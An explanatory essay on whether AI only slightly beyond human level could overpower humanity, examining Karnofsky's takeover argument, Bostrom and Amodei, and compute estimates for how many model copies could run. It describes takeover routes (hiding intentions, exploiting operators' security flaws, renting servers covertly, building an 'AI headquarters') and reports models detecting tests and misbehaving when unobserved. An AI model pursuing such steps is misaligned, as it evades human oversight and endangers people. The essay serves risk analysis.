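# Could a mildly superintelligent AI defeat humanity? The argument, and the compute needed to run many copies

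## What do "mildly superintelligent" and "a copy" mean?

People who study AI safety have long debated whether AI systems could overpower humanity and how capable they would have to be. Much of the early writing assumed a machine far beyond human understanding. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that systems with roughly human abilities would be enough, because whoever built the first of them could run an enormous number at once. Others reply that such systems may be so expensive to run that only a few copies, or slow ones, would exist at first.

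Karnofsky uses "defeat" literally, to mean that AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The term covers permanent captivity as well as extinction, but not lesser harms such as subtle manipulation or a badly informed public.

Karnofsky also separates whether AIs *could* win such a conflict from whether they *would* start one. He leaves motives to other essays and asks the reader to suppose that, for some odd reason, people keep building AI systems that coordinate with one another to overthrow them. The dispute over numbers is only about what happens next. This supposition assumes a lot, since it gives the AIs a shared goal and the willingness to cooperate, so a "yes" does not establish how likely a takeover is. Karnofsky still thinks the "could" question should be answered first, because very few things in the world could end civilisation if they tried, and anyone about to build another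 should be nervous before hearing any theory of its motives.

### How far above human?

Karnofsky uses "human-level AI" to mean AI that can do more or less any intellectual task a person could do working remotely from a computer. It has no body, but remote work depends little on having one.

A mildly superintelligent system is a step above this. It is somewhat better than the best humans at most intellectual work, but people can still follow what it does. The closest term in the literature is "intermediate superintelligence". Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, uses it in *Intermediate Superintelligence* for the point at which AI begins to modestly outperform people at almost all economically valuable tasks, including complex, open-ended work such as designing better AI systems. He contrasts this stage with the usual picture of machines that are as far above humans as humans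 are above mice.

Older definitions of superintelligence usually describe an intellect far beyond the human level. The statistician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass the cleverest person alive in every intellectual activity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), likewise reserved "superintelligence" for an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, used "AI" for human-level intelligence, "AI+" for anything greater, and "AI++" for anything far greater. In these terms, mild superintelligence is at the bottom of AI+, and Bostrom's superintelligence is AI++.

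How far an AI can surpass humans and still count as "mildly" superintelligent is a matter of judgement. Newman offers two comparisons. Computers beat people at multiplying large numbers by an astronomical factor, while he likens their advantage at chess to that of an assault rifle over a musket. The chess gap is closer to what "mild" suggests, but it may still be too wide, because the best human players now almost never beat the best programs.

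Real systems also reach these levels unevenly across tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported a test of six models on real tasks from its own staff's work. According to the summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, none of the six met the standard that Epoch sets for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on its index of general capability. The test covers only one small institute's work, but that work is ordinary remote work, which is the basis for the definition of human-level AI. The philosopher Toby Ord concedes in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that "human-level" is an awkward label for systems much better than people at some tasks and much worse at others, but he keeps it and suggests applying it one job at a time.

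### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) describes three ways a mind could be superintelligent. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, and baking better cakes.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. Bostrom's example is a whole brain emulation, a working simulation of a human brain on a computer. An emulation running at ten thousand times human speed would read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, according to his passage quoted in the blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). This is reasonable, since four hours at that speed amount to 40,000 hours of thought, or about four and a half years without sleep.

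A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation. Companies, governments and academic fields are weak versions that already exist. Such a system improves when it gains members or organises them better, and it does best on work that can be split into parts and done in parallel. Extra members add little when the work can't be split. In the guide's example of finding one fact on the internet, a person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel finish only slightly sooner than one.

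A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. The difference is like the one between humans and other animals. A chimpanzee whose brain ran a thousand times faster would still not learn algebra.

Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the other two, so the forms differ in what they can do directly but not in what they can ultimately achieve. A single mildly superintelligent copy has only a small edge in quality, but a million well-organised copies might amount to a collective superintelligence in Bostrom's full sense. "Mild" therefore describes the individual copy and may not describe the population. In *Scaling inference*, Ryan Kidd reads Karnofsky's scenario this way, as a threat from speed and coordination rather than from a great leap in the quality of thought.

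### What it takes to run a model

Whether a million copies could exist depends on computing power. A language model is a very long list of numbers called parameters. Developers set these numbers by training the model once, at great expense, before it goes into use. Running the trained model is called inference, and each run costs money. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

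The unit of compute in both cases is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation on a computer. FLOP/s is the number of those operations a machine performs each second. The compute needed to train a model is therefore measured in FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP/s.

As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains that each parameter in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters therefore needs about 200 billion FLOP per token, or about 200 trillion FLOP for an answer of 750 words (1,000 tokens). Many models use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V3, for example, has roughly 700 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion of them for any one token. The rule leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates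 a new token to the text before it. Attention takes more compute as the text gets longer, so the rule underestimates the compute needed to work through very long documents.

Training the same model costs far more. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* puts a token seen in training at about three times the price of a token at inference, and the amount of text in a modern training run at around 10 trillion tokens. For the model with 100 billion active parameters that gives

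600 billion FLOP × 10 trillion tokens = 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

The largest training run in Epoch AI's overview of its findings, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly eighty times as much. Even the smaller amount of compute, used for inference instead, would generate 30 trillion tokens of output. A developer that has enough compute to train such a model therefore already has the hardware to run it on a very large scale.

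### Copies, workers and copy-years

A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task. Copies can share chips and a single stored set of parameters. Epoch models inference on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion parameters. The rack loads the parameters once and works on many requests at the same time. It benefits from each added user up to roughly 870 users when requests are about 8,000 tokens long, but only up to about 130 when they are 25,000 tokens long. Each request running in parallel counts as a copy, so the number of copies depends partly on how much text each one has to keep in its context.

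Unlike new employees, copies don't need to be taught. Newman notes that if one AI on a team has acquired rare expertise, the team can clone that instance, including its memories, so nobody has to wait for the one colleague who knows how the system works.

A human-equivalent worker is a different unit. It is the amount of running AI needed to do one person's work in a working day, however many copies that takes. Counting workers requires an exchange rate between tokens and human labour, and estimates of that rate vary. In an essay on "digital workers", Epoch AI tried two methods. The first starts from the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, which comes to about 240,000 tokens over eight hours. The second starts from software tasks that METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had timed with human programmers. OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and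 a million tokens on a task that took a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a full day's work. The highest estimate is 33 times the lowest.

The third unit, the copy-year, is one copy running for one year. It measures total running time, as a person-year measures labour, regardless of how many copies run at once.

A hypothetical example shows how much the units differ. Suppose a company runs the model with 100 billion active parameters on a cluster that delivers 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s in practice. At 200 billion FLOP per token, the cluster produces a million tokens per second, or 86.4 billion a day. Suppose also that each copy writes 50 tokens per second and the company has the cluster for six months.

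| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 1 million tokens per second ÷ 50 per copy | 20,000 |
| Human-equivalent workers, at 240,000 tokens per working day | 86.4 billion ÷ 240,000 | 360,000 |
| Human-equivalent workers, at 8 million tokens per working day | 86.4 billion ÷ 8 million | 10,800 |
| Copy-years | 20,000 copies × half a year | 10,000 |

The hardware is the same in every row. At the first exchange rate, there are more workers than copies because each copy runs day and night and gets through as many tokens as eighteen people. At the other rate, the copies use so many tokens for the same work that it takes nearly two of them to replace one person. The number of copy-years depends on the length of the lease. If the company kept the cluster for three years, the total would be 60,000, but no more copies would be running on any given day.

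Published figures often mix these units. Karnofsky's figure of several hundred million copies running for about a year each is in copy-years, because he divides the FLOP needed for training by the FLOP/s needed to run one copy. The "millions" of copies that Ord quotes from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, are copies running at once, and Epoch's digital workers are human-equivalents. These figures measure different quantities, so it would be a mistake to treat them as competing estimates.

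### Why the number matters

A mildly superintelligent copy is something like one extremely gifted person with an internet connection, and no such person in history has overpowered the world alone. If systems of this kind could defeat humanity, it would have to be mostly because of how many there are, how fast they run and how well they work together. An estimate of the number of copies that is wrong by a factor of a thousand could therefore change the answer. The number hardly matters for a machine as far above people as Bostrom imagined, because one such system might out-plan and out-invent everyone.

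A recent development called inference scaling affects that estimate. It means getting better results from a model by letting it use more compute on each task, usually by having it write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. This leaves compute for fewer copies. In his Forethought essay, Ord calculates that if each task takes a hundred times the inference compute, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks at once.

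## How could AIs barely more capable than people defeat humanity?

The older argument that AI could overpower humanity assumes a machine far more intelligent than any person, and it starts from a comparison between people and animals. Bostrom's short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) attributes humanity's dominance to its brains rather than to strong muscles or sharp teeth. His 2014 book of the same title adds that the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence.

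Bostrom calls the abilities that would matter most in a takeover "cognitive superpowers". The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 8* lists six: improving one's own intelligence, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and making money. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds what the rest of civilisation can do combined. A system wouldn't need all six at the start, because it could use one to acquire the others. For instance, an AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills. In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build a system that gets better at improving itself until it does most of that work and its intelligence rises rapidly. It then makes a long-term plan, behaves well while it prepares in secret, and later acts in the open, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

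The guide also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who thinks Bostrom is wrong to assume that a large gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in power. Brains had already grown a great deal before humans appeared, without giving animals such power. Elephants have far larger brains than mice but don't rule over them, and Davis asks whether a supercomputer might relate to people in the same way.

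Holden Karnofsky's 2022 argument doesn't depend on what a mind much smarter than ours could do. He said in an interview that there was a lot of room to debate that question (Wiblin and Harris, 2023, *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over*). He thinks the entire case for concern works even if no AI ever becomes smarter than the most capable humans, because people can copy an AI but not a human.

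### Human-level skill in very large numbers

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, asks the reader to imagine a huge and fast-growing population of highly skilled humans on another planet. They want to bring down civilisation on Earth but can act only through the internet. He thinks people on Earth should worry about them, and about a large population of AIs for the same reason.

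He assumes that each AI might have skills like those of unusually well-paid people, such as scientists, software engineers and quantitative traders.

Karnofsky bases his figure of several hundred million copies, each running for about a year, on Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much compute it would take to train and to run a transformative AI system. The figure, derived in the next section, relies on the report's premise that training takes far more compute than running. That many copies would be more than 1,000 times the number of people who work at Intel or Google, more than 100 times the active and reserve personnel of the US armed forces, and equal to 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

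To keep his example concrete, Karnofsky reads Cotra's report as predicting that transformative AI will arrive as a single system from one massive training run, although the report is meant to set bounds and doesn't predict this. He also assumes that the system arrives fairly soon, around 2036, and says a later date would only make the population of AI copies larger.

### Growth through earnings and research

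An AI population equal in size to 5–10% of the human workforce isn't yet a match for humanity, so the argument also depends on that population growing. Karnofsky expects it to grow in two ways.

AIs that can do skilled work can earn money, and their owners can spend it on more hardware. AIs acting on their own might also rent hardware through human allies or by posing as ordinary customers, since companies that rent out servers don't usually need to meet their customers. Karnofsky thinks this could quickly produce a population of billions of AIs, with a "virtual economy" at least as large as the human one.

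The AIs could also research how to run AI more efficiently. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, Karnofsky says that human researchers had cut the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly fifteenfold in a decade or less. As far as he knows, they did this mostly by sitting at computers, thinking of ideas and trying them, and he sees no reason why AIs couldn't do the same. If they made AI twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many copies, and those copies could look for the next improvement. Five doublings would turn 300 million copies into 9.6 billion, more than the number of people alive.

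Human populations once grew through a similar loop. More people had more ideas, the ideas produced more resources, and the resources supported more people. The loop ended a couple of hundred years ago, when people stopped having more children as they got richer. Karnofsky thinks AI could restart it, because an owner can turn money directly into more AIs.

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly good ideas become harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the one before, the growing workforce completes each doubling faster than the last. If it takes more than twice as much, growth slows. Karnofsky thinks there is "at least a decent chance" of explosive growth. He also expects bottlenecks, because some research requires real-world experiments and construction that take time however many researchers there are.

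### Coordination

Hundreds of millions of AIs threaten humanity only if enough of them act together. Karnofsky assumes they do and says little about how they would coordinate. In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he writes that there seem to be many options, such as opening email accounts and writing to each other.

Email would let AIs communicate, but it wouldn't give them a common aim or a reason to trust each other, and their owners might read the messages. It is easier to assume cooperation among copies of a single model, which share the same parameters and so plausibly the same goals, than among AIs that rival companies trained separately and that have different jobs and owners.

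Karnofsky was less sure a year later. In the interview he says that near-human-level AIs might have their own goals but coordinate poorly, or be unable to overcome humans reliably, and so end up cooperating with people a lot of the time. People might then use them as allies to build stronger AIs that were also on humanity's side. This concession is significant because it applies to the same systems as his original argument. His "could" is therefore best read as meaning that AIs at this level could defeat humanity if they coordinated well, and he doesn't claim to know that they would.

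### Why the AIs would need a headquarters

The AIs' main weakness, which humans don't share, is that each copy exists only while a computer is running it, and people own the computers. If it became obvious that the AIs were trying to defeat humanity, people could get rid of most of them by shutting down or attacking the few areas where most of the servers are.

Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave themselves at first for this reason. In his main scenario, businesses and governments adopt AI because it is profitable. AIs become involved in high-level decisions at companies and perhaps operate cars, robots and military drones. Some AIs cause trouble in scattered incidents, but these aren't serious enough to make the world give up the technology. The other AIs wait for a chance to act together.

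Before that moment they would need at least one "AI headquarters", Karnofsky's name for property that AIs control and where they can safely run servers and factories, do research, make plans and build military equipment. He suggests several ways to get one. AIs could use persuasion, payment or threats to get people to hold the property in their own names, which would not look unusual to the authorities. They could exploit security flaws at the company that runs them and use its servers for their own purposes while appearing to be hard at work. If they already operated military equipment, they might defend a piece of territory or make a deal with a government.

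A headquarters protects the AIs even though people could still physically unplug servers, because they may not know which ones to unplug, may not agree that they need to, or may fear what would happen if they tried. Observers might see that AIs at some site wanted autonomy and were behaving unethically, but not realize how large the threat was. The AIs there could acquire enough weapons and human allies that others would hesitate to attack the site, as they hesitate to attack many small countries. The AIs could also spread across many sites, some of them hidden.

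In the last stage, the headquarters has enough resources to attack, and AIs around the world join in. People could shut down the AIs they noticed, but by then they would depend on AI for much of their own strength and would struggle to get any use out of their servers and robots. Karnofsky leaves open how the AIs would defeat humanity. They might build overwhelming amounts of military equipment, take over or disable most of everyone else's, develop extremely powerful weapons, or combine these. He calls the account speculative and offers it as a set of examples, because his main claim is that people shouldn't count on any one way of stopping so large a population of AIs.

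Karnofsky says that a relatively modest amount of property could house a huge population of AIs. This is true if each copy needs little hardware. If each one needed a great deal, a headquarters with millions of them would have to be an enormous data centre, which the AIs would find much harder to pay for, hide or divide among several sites.

Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately run only a few AIs. He thinks a single AI that escaped could still copy itself onto other people's computers. A later section examines this scenario.

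### Bodies, rival AIs and warning signs

Karnofsky argues that AIs without bodies could still be dangerous, contrary to a common objection, because they could recruit human allies, operate robots and military equipment remotely, and make money. Dario Amodei makes much the same argument in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), and adds that AIs could take control of existing machines such as self-driving cars, speed up the development of new robots, or pay large numbers of people to do things for them. He points out that people already do a great deal for others they have never met.

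This answers the objection without assuming that AIs coordinate, since a single AI with money could also hire people. But it doesn't show that AIs could act quickly. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei lists the speed of the outside world among the limits on even very intelligent systems. Cells grow at a fixed rate, hardware takes time to build, and people take time to reply to messages.

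Others object that many companies and governments will have AI, so a balance of power will stop any one system from winning. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable reply to many horror stories about new military technology. He thinks it fails here if AIs collectively have different goals from humans and are willing to coordinate against humans. He says the outcome would then depend on the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

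Here Karnofsky assumes coordination without arguing for it. People who hope for a balance of power expect that AIs with different makers and owners won't all take the same side, and he gives them no reason to change their minds. His own best case, which he describes in the interview, includes a balance in which safe AIs outnumber dangerous ones and keep them in check, much as law-abiding people now keep criminals in check. A large population of AIs could therefore protect humanity as easily as threaten it, depending on how many are on humanity's side.

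Amodei gives reasons to doubt the balance. AI companies use broadly similar methods to train their systems and make them behave well, so those methods could fail everywhere at once. Training is also so expensive that all the systems in use might derive from a handful of base models. These points make it more likely that many AIs would go wrong together, but those AIs wouldn't necessarily share a goal. Another of his reasons doesn't require different systems to coordinate. Where a technology favours attackers over defenders, a small fraction of hostile AIs could do great damage even if most AIs were helping to defend.

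Finally, Karnofsky guesses that there would be some warning signs of a takeover but doubts that they would be enough for people to stop it early. He compares a takeover to civil wars and revolutions, in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see an opportunity to coordinate and win.

He is right that a warning doesn't guarantee a response in time, even if AIs don't coordinate. But revolutions start suddenly because many people decide to act at the same moment, and his comparison assumes that AIs can do this too. His reply also depends on fast progress. Karnofsky says in the interview that he wouldn't be very worried if the world had a decade with AIs slightly below human level, another with AIs at about that level, and a third with AIs a little above it, because people could adapt as they went.

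There is some evidence that people could miss signs of danger in a single model. Amodei reports that one of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could recognise that it was being tested during some of the company's pre-release safety checks. In a separate experiment, Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal workings so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and its behaviour got worse. These results are a reason to be careful about relying on tests, but they are much weaker evidence that millions of AIs could prepare an uprising without anyone noticing.

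### From human-level to mildly superhuman

Karnofsky's argument is about AIs at roughly human level. A mildly superintelligent system would be somewhat better at nearly everything those AIs would need to do, including earning money, making software more efficient, finding security flaws and planning. If human-level AIs could defeat humanity because there were so many of them, slightly more capable ones should be able to do it more easily.

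This follows only if there are about as many copies of the better model as there would be of the human-level one, and so only if each copy needs about as much compute. Suppose there would be 300 million human-level copies. If each copy of the better model took ten times as much compute, the same computers could run 30 million. If each took a thousand times as much, they could run 300,000. Karnofsky's original population is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google or Intel, so a thousandfold rise in compute per copy would leave a workforce about the size of one large technology company. Its members would be brilliant and would work around the clock, but it is far less clear that they could overpower everyone else.

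Karnofsky partly addresses this problem in a footnote. He says that a developer might run fewer copies of a scaled-up model, but that their total productivity should be at least as high as that of several hundred million human-like copies. Presumably he reasons that a developer would choose the larger model only if it got more work done. That makes sense if a cheap human-level model already exists, but not if the first system to reach or pass human level is itself very expensive, because the developer then has no cheaper one to run instead.

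People who dispute this premise because of cost can accept Karnofsky's points about skill, coordination and a headquarters, but they deny that the first mildly superintelligent systems would be cheap enough to run in such numbers.

### Amodei's "country of geniuses"

The same premises appear in *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI by Amodei, who runs a leading AI company. The essay describes "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything on a computer that a remote worker can do, at a level above the most capable humans. It works alone for hours, days or weeks at a time. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can do unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

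Amodei repeated the definition in January 2026 in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay about the risks. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described it as a sequel written to jar others and provoke a public debate. He asks the reader to imagine being the national security adviser of a major state when a country of 50 million such geniuses suddenly appears, able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that anyone else takes. Amodei thinks this country would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. Like Karnofsky, he separates ability from motive, and he says the key question is how likely the country is to make that choice. He rejects the view that powerful AI will inevitably turn on people, and thinks humanity's odds are good if people act carefully.

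Amodei's geniuses are a step above Karnofsky's AIs and closer to mild superintelligence, and some of them would be hard to match in any field. The total amount of thinking is similar, since fifty million minds at ten times human speed do as much as 500 million at normal speed, which is roughly Karnofsky's several hundred million. But Amodeiப offers the 50 million as a thought experiment rather than an estimate. He is also inconsistent about speed, since the 2026 essay says elsewhere that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans.

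Amodei's agreement with Karnofsky is only weak confirmation. He knows a great deal about what it costs to train and run large models, but he also has a commercial interest in people believing that these models will soon be very powerful. The two men aren't fully independent either, because Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky mentions this conflict of interest in the interview with Wiblin and Harris.

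Amodei also gives little argument for the premise that each copy does not need much compute to run. He remarks that millions of copies match the projected size of computing clusters by about 2027, which Fortune (2026) reported as a prediction. Otherwise, he includes the low compute requirement in his definition of powerful AI. An equally clever system that needed the whole cluster to run a single copy would not be a country of geniuses in a datacentre.

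## How many copies could run on the computers that trained the model?

Karnofsky gets his several hundred million copies from a single division. If the developer runs the model on its training chips for as long as the training took, it has the same number of FLOP to spend a second time. This gives a general rule:

copy-years = training compute ÷ (FLOP/s for one copy × seconds in a year)

A year has about 31.5 million seconds. If training took a year, a result of ten million copy-years means the cluster could run ten million copies at once for that long. If a cluster twice as large did the same training in six months, it could run twenty million copies at once for six months.

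Karnofsky compares the cost of training a model to what Microsoft spent developing Windows, and the cost of running a copy to the small cost of using Windows on one computer. This illustrates the difference in cost, but not why training affects how many copies can run. Microsoft can't turn its programmers' hours into more computers that run Windows, but an AI developer spends much of its training budget on chips that can also run the model.

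### Karnofsky's figures and where they come from

In a footnote to *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system takes 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP/s to run. Then

10^30 FLOP ÷ 10^14 FLOP/s = 10^16 seconds,

and 10^16 seconds is about 317 million years, which he rounds to 300 million. The training figure is very large by present standards, about 2,000 times the compute that went into Grok 4.

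Both inputs come from *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra wanted to know when a developer could afford to train such a system. Nobody knew how much compute that would take, so she used the human brain as a guide.

Cotra based her estimate of the compute needed to run the system on Joe Carlsmith's study of the brain for Open Philanthropy. Her central estimate for the brain is about 10^15 FLOP/s. She multiplied it by ten, because engineers' designs may be less efficient than the brain, to get about 10^16 FLOP per "subjective second". Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her report, defines a subjective second as the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second. A person reading English processes three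 or four words in a second. A copy that uses 10^16 FLOP/s therefore works at about human speed.

For training, Cotra multiplies three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples

The number of examples grows with the number of parameters. The middle term is the "effective horizon length", which is roughly how long it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. This might be a second for predicting the next word and months for running a research project. Cotra calls the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

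Dividing this product by the compute needed to run the model removes the first term and leaves the total subjective time the model spends in training. Karnofsky's system therefore needs about 300 million years of experience to reach human level, and the same amount of compute can then run it for about 300 million years of work. The number of copies is so large because AI systems learn much more slowly than people do.

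Karnofsky moved both inputs away from Cotra's central values to describe a world in which AI arrives fairly early. His 10^30 FLOP is about ten times what she expected to be available for a training run in 2036, and near the 30th percentile of her estimate of what a short-horizon system would need. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky gives her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 as more than 10%.

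He assumes that running one copy takes 10^14 FLOP/s. He describes this as about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, but it is a hundredth of the 10^16 FLOP/s she gives for a transformative model. It is a tenth of her estimate for the brain, which may be the number he had in mind. With her central estimate for a transformative model, the same compute would run a hundredth as many copies, so his 10^30 FLOP would give about 3 million copy-years.

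Karnofsky also says Cotra's central assumptions would raise his figure. The table applies the rule to several of her median estimates for training. Her short, medium and long horizons have midpoints of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. The "lifetime anchor" starts from the computation a brain does between birth and age 32, which Cotra then adjusts upward.

| Assumptions | Training compute (FLOP) | FLOP/s per copy | Copy-years |
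|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's figures | 10^30 | 10^14 | 320 million |
| Karnofsky's training figure with Cotra's running cost | 10^30 | 10^16 | 3.2 million |
| Cotra, lifetime anchor | 10^28 | 10^16 | 32,000 |
| Cotra, short horizon | 10^31 | 10^16 | 32 million |
| Cotra, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 10^16 | 95 billion |
| Cotra, long horizon | 10^38 | 10^16 | 320 trillion |

Karnofsky's estimate holds for the medium and long horizons, to which Cotra gave half of her total weight. The short horizon gives only a tenth of his figure, although Epoch AI puts the median for that case at 10^32 FLOP, which would raise the result to 320 million copies. The lifetime anchor, to which she gave a weight of 5%, gives about as many copies as one large company has employees.

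Estimates of the number of copies vary enormously, mostly because estimates of training compute do. According to Karnofsky, the technical reviewers of Cotra's report found its treatment of different kinds of task, where the horizon enters the estimate, the most contentious part. Some thought that training AI to do the important tasks would take less compute than she assumed. People usually read that as a reason to expect AI sooner, but under the copy-years rule it is also a reason to expect fewer copies.

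Better algorithms could also lower the count. Cotra's training figures assume the methods of 2020, and she expected algorithmic progress to make training about 30% more efficient each year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, reports that training efficiency has instead roughly tripled every year. The number of copies falls in proportion if new methods reduce only the compute needed for training, but stays the same if they reduce the compute needed to run a model by the same factor. The retrospective also argues that current systems have already ruled out a horizon of seconds and that hours to days is more plausible, which raises the number. The figure of 300 million is therefore better treated as an illustration than as a forecast.

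### Finnveden's version for language models

Estimates can now be based on language models as well as the brain, because developers know a good deal about how much compute these models take to train and run. Lukas Finnveden applied the same reasoning to language models in *Before smart AI, there will be many mediocre or specialized AIs* (2023).

Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. Running the model takes 2N FLOP per token. Training takes three times as much per token, or 6ND FLOP in total. Finnveden explains that training takes more because, after running the model on each token, the computer works backwards through the model to adjust its parameters, which takes about twice as many FLOP as the forward step.

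If training lasted T seconds, the cluster must have delivered 6ND ÷ T FLOP/s. Using that compute to run the model gives

(6ND ÷ T) ÷ 2N = 3D ÷ T tokens per second.

N cancels out. During training, the cluster processed D ÷ T tokens per second, and each token took three times as much compute as it would when running the model. Once training ends, the same cluster can therefore run the model at 3D ÷ T tokens per second.

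The first section's example, a model with 100 billion active parameters, fits this formula. Training it on 10 trillion tokens took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take a cluster delivering 2 × 10^17 FLOP/s 30 million seconds, a little under a year. Three times 10 trillion tokens, divided by 30 million seconds, is a million tokens per second, the output the example assumed.

### Why costlier training means more copies

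A bigger and more expensive model leaves room for fewer copies on a fixed set of chips. But its developer must also have had more chips, and the formula shows which effect is larger.

Suppose a developer makes a model ten times as large and trains it on the same data in the same length of time. Training then needs a cluster ten times as large, but each token of output also takes ten times as much compute, so the new cluster produces as many tokens per second as the old one did with the smaller model. In practice, developers also give larger models more data. The 2022 study that introduced the Chinchilla model found that training compute is best used with about 20 tokens of data per parameter. At that ratio, a model ten times as large gets ten times as much data, so training takes a hundred times as much compute. Each token of output takes only ten times as much, so a cluster large enough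 to train the model in the same time can produce ten times as many tokens per second.

In Finnveden's examples, a cluster that trains a model with 100 trillion parameters for a year at the Chinchilla ratio can then run it at about 200 million tokens per second. For a model with a quadrillion parameters, the cluster can produce about 2 billion tokens per second. A longer horizon has the same effect as more data because it increases the compute needed to train the model but not to run it.

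Training a model with 100 trillion parameters takes 1.2 × 10^30 FLOP, almost exactly Karnofsky's budget, so the two methods can be compared. Cotra puts ordinary speech at about 2.5 words per second, or a little over three tokens. At that pace, 200 million tokens per second is enough for about 60 million copies. This is a fifth of Karnofsky's number, mainly because a model of that size needs nearly seven times the compute per copy that he assumed. Two quite different methods agree to within a factor of ten, which gives some support to an estimate of tens or hundreds of millions of copies, provided that human-level AI needs a training run that large.

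### At least 23 million tokens a second

If human-level AI needs much less training compute than that, the developer's own cluster will be able to run fewer copies. Finnveden points out that a small training run would also use only a small part of the world's chips, leaving many others to run the model. He uses this to estimate a minimum number of copies.

In 2023 he estimated that the world's suitable chips could together perform about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. He assumed that people would want to use at least a quarter of that, 10^21 FLOP/s, to run human-level AI if they had the option. The number of copies would be lowest if training the model had used that whole quarter for a year. A smaller model would need less compute per copy, so the same chips could run more copies, and a larger model would have needed a bigger cluster to train.

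He calculates that these chips could produce about 23 million tokens per second. The formula 3D ÷ T, with 2 FLOP per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, gives about 31 million. This assumes a year of training at 10^21 FLOP/s, which is enough for a model with about 16 trillion parameters.

The two results differ because Finnveden uses 4 FLOP per parameter instead of 2, to allow for chips that spend only half of their capacity on useful arithmetic. This halves the effective compute, but it doesn't halve the output, because the developer also ends up with a smaller model, of about 11 trillion parameters, that is cheaper to run. Output falls by a factor of the square root of two, from 31 million to about 22 million, which matches his answer apart from rounding. (In his last line Finnveden writes 1.6 × 10^13 parameters, which belongs to the calculation with 2 FLOP. His 23 million comes from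 the correct size, 1.1 × 10^13.)

If each copy produced 50 tokens per second, this would be enough for nearly 500,000 copies. If each ran at the pace of speech, it would be enough for about 7 million. Finnveden doubts that people could divide most tasks well enough to make good use of millions of models in parallel. A later section discusses the choice between more copies and faster ones.

He also qualifies the word "minimum". Many of the world's chips don't have enough memory to run such a large model, and he thinks a quarter of the total is probably too high. But specialised hardware matters less for running a model than for training it, so some chips that couldn't have trained the model could still run it. Developers can also reduce the computing resources needed by storing the parameters less precisely or by training a smaller model to imitate the large one.

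The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has changed since Finnveden wrote, at least for models that use only some of their parameters for each token. *Slowdown After 2028* describes a January 2025 paper which found that such models do best with about three times as much data per active parameter when they use an eighth of their parameters, and about six times as much when they use one in 32. With a fixed training budget, a developer would then build a model with fewer active parameters and train it on more text. Finnveden's 23 million copies would rise to about 40 million in the first case and 56 million in the second. These increases are modest compared with the other uncertainties.

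Even 23 million tokens per second is far more than the number of human AI researchers, so Finnveden concludes that AI systems could do more research in total than people while each token was still worth much less than a second of a researcher's thought. A large population of mediocre or specialised AIs would then change the world before any individual copy reached human level. He notes that this assumes numbers or speed can make up for a lack of ability. If they can't, people would keep doing most of the research until AI became good enough to take it over suddenly, which is closer to what Karnofsky describes.

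### Could a developer that spent everything on training afford to run anything?

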